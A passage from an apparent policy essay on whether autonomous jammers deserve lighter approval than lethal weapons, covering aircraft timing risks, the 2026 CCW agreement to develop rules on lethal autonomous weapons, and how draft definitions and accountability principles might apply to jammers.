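The Strategist argues for lighter rules on jamming because it is reversible. It accepts that a jammer can disrupt civilian communications but argues that the risk is fundamentally different from that of a weapon that selects human targets. This comparison is fair but incomplete. If the base had fired a missile at the drone, fragments could have fallen on a village, and no one could have switched the missile off. Requiring the same approval for jammers and missiles could push a commander towards the more dangerous weapon if only that one had been approved.

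But jamming is reversible only if the signal stops before the harm happens. An aircraft 300 metres above the ground and descending at 3.5 metres a second has about 86 seconds before it lands or hits something. If the jamming lasts 30 seconds and the receiver takes another 30 to recover, the pilots get their position back with 26 seconds left. If the jamming lasts 60 seconds, the receiver recovers 4 seconds after the aircraft would have reached the ground, so the pilots have to notice the problem and climb away. An airliner cruising at 10 km has far more time.

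Switching the jammer off also does not undo the damage if a jammed drone crashes into a nearby house or comes down in another country. "Non-lethal" is therefore a poor reason by itself for lighter rules, since it describes the jammer's signal and not the place where people use it. Lighter approval would be easier to justify for short, low-power jamming where no aircraft depends on the jammed signal and a falling drone would hit nothing important. The same jammer could need a fuller review beside an airport. Setting the level of review by location would take more work than applying one rule to all non-kinetic weapons, because somebody would have to check the surroundings each time a unit moved.

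### The international rules that states agreed to draft

On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to develop international rules on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026)). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" the rules (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). A group of government experts will write the rules and can recommend whether they should be binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

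It is still undecided whether the rules will cover jammers. Lundgren and Wood quote the description that the expert group agreed in September, which covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator and "in a way that results in loss of life". The description does not mention electronic effects. An earlier draft from the group, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), made clear that a lethal system remains covered even when used only to damage objects or injure people. That draft did not mention interference with signals either, and it required the system to include at least one weapon without specifying whether a transmitter counts as one.

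The group's chair read the description broadly. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, he said that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or main function. Under this reading, a jammer's maker could not escape the rules just by showing that it designed the jammer to be harmless. Lundgren and Wood object that this makes the description far too broad, since a weapon that attacks only equipment can still kill people with falling debris. Their objection applies to the jammer too, because an armed drone that loses its navigation can fall on a house.

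On a narrower reading, one could also argue that the jammer did not engage any target lethally, because the airliner was never its target and the drone had nobody on board. An autonomous jammer that disables a crewed aircraft's navigation near the ground would be much harder to exclude. A jammer that is part of a system with missiles would probably be covered along with the rest of the system.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the word "identifying" as one of the most debated points at an earlier session, when the draft covered systems that "select and engage" a target. The word might exclude crude jammers from the rules. Much jamming denies a signal to everyone in an area, as Lundgren and Wood note, and a crude jammer that floods a whole band does not identify anything. A jammer that recognises one drone and jams only its frequencies would be covered, even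 though the crude one is more likely to disrupt an airliner.

States may still narrow the description, though the ICRC (2026) urged them to keep its full scope. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that one paragraph would not prevent autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person had already authorised. If other states adopt that reading, an aircraft's automatic jammer could be covered by the rules and still be lawful to use.

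The September report also contains measures on responsibility and accountability, as its chair explained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. In March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had welcomed, in *Box V* (2026), a draft recognising that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. That principle would prevent the commander from arguing in his defence that the jammer set its own power, but it would not settle how to divide the blame among him, the official, the developer and the two governments.

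For now, the American directive exempts a jammer from senior review because of how the Pentagon intends to use it, while the description in the UN draft depends on what a weapon can do. The same jammer could therefore avoid senior review as a non-lethal weapon under the directive and still count as lethal under the UN draft.
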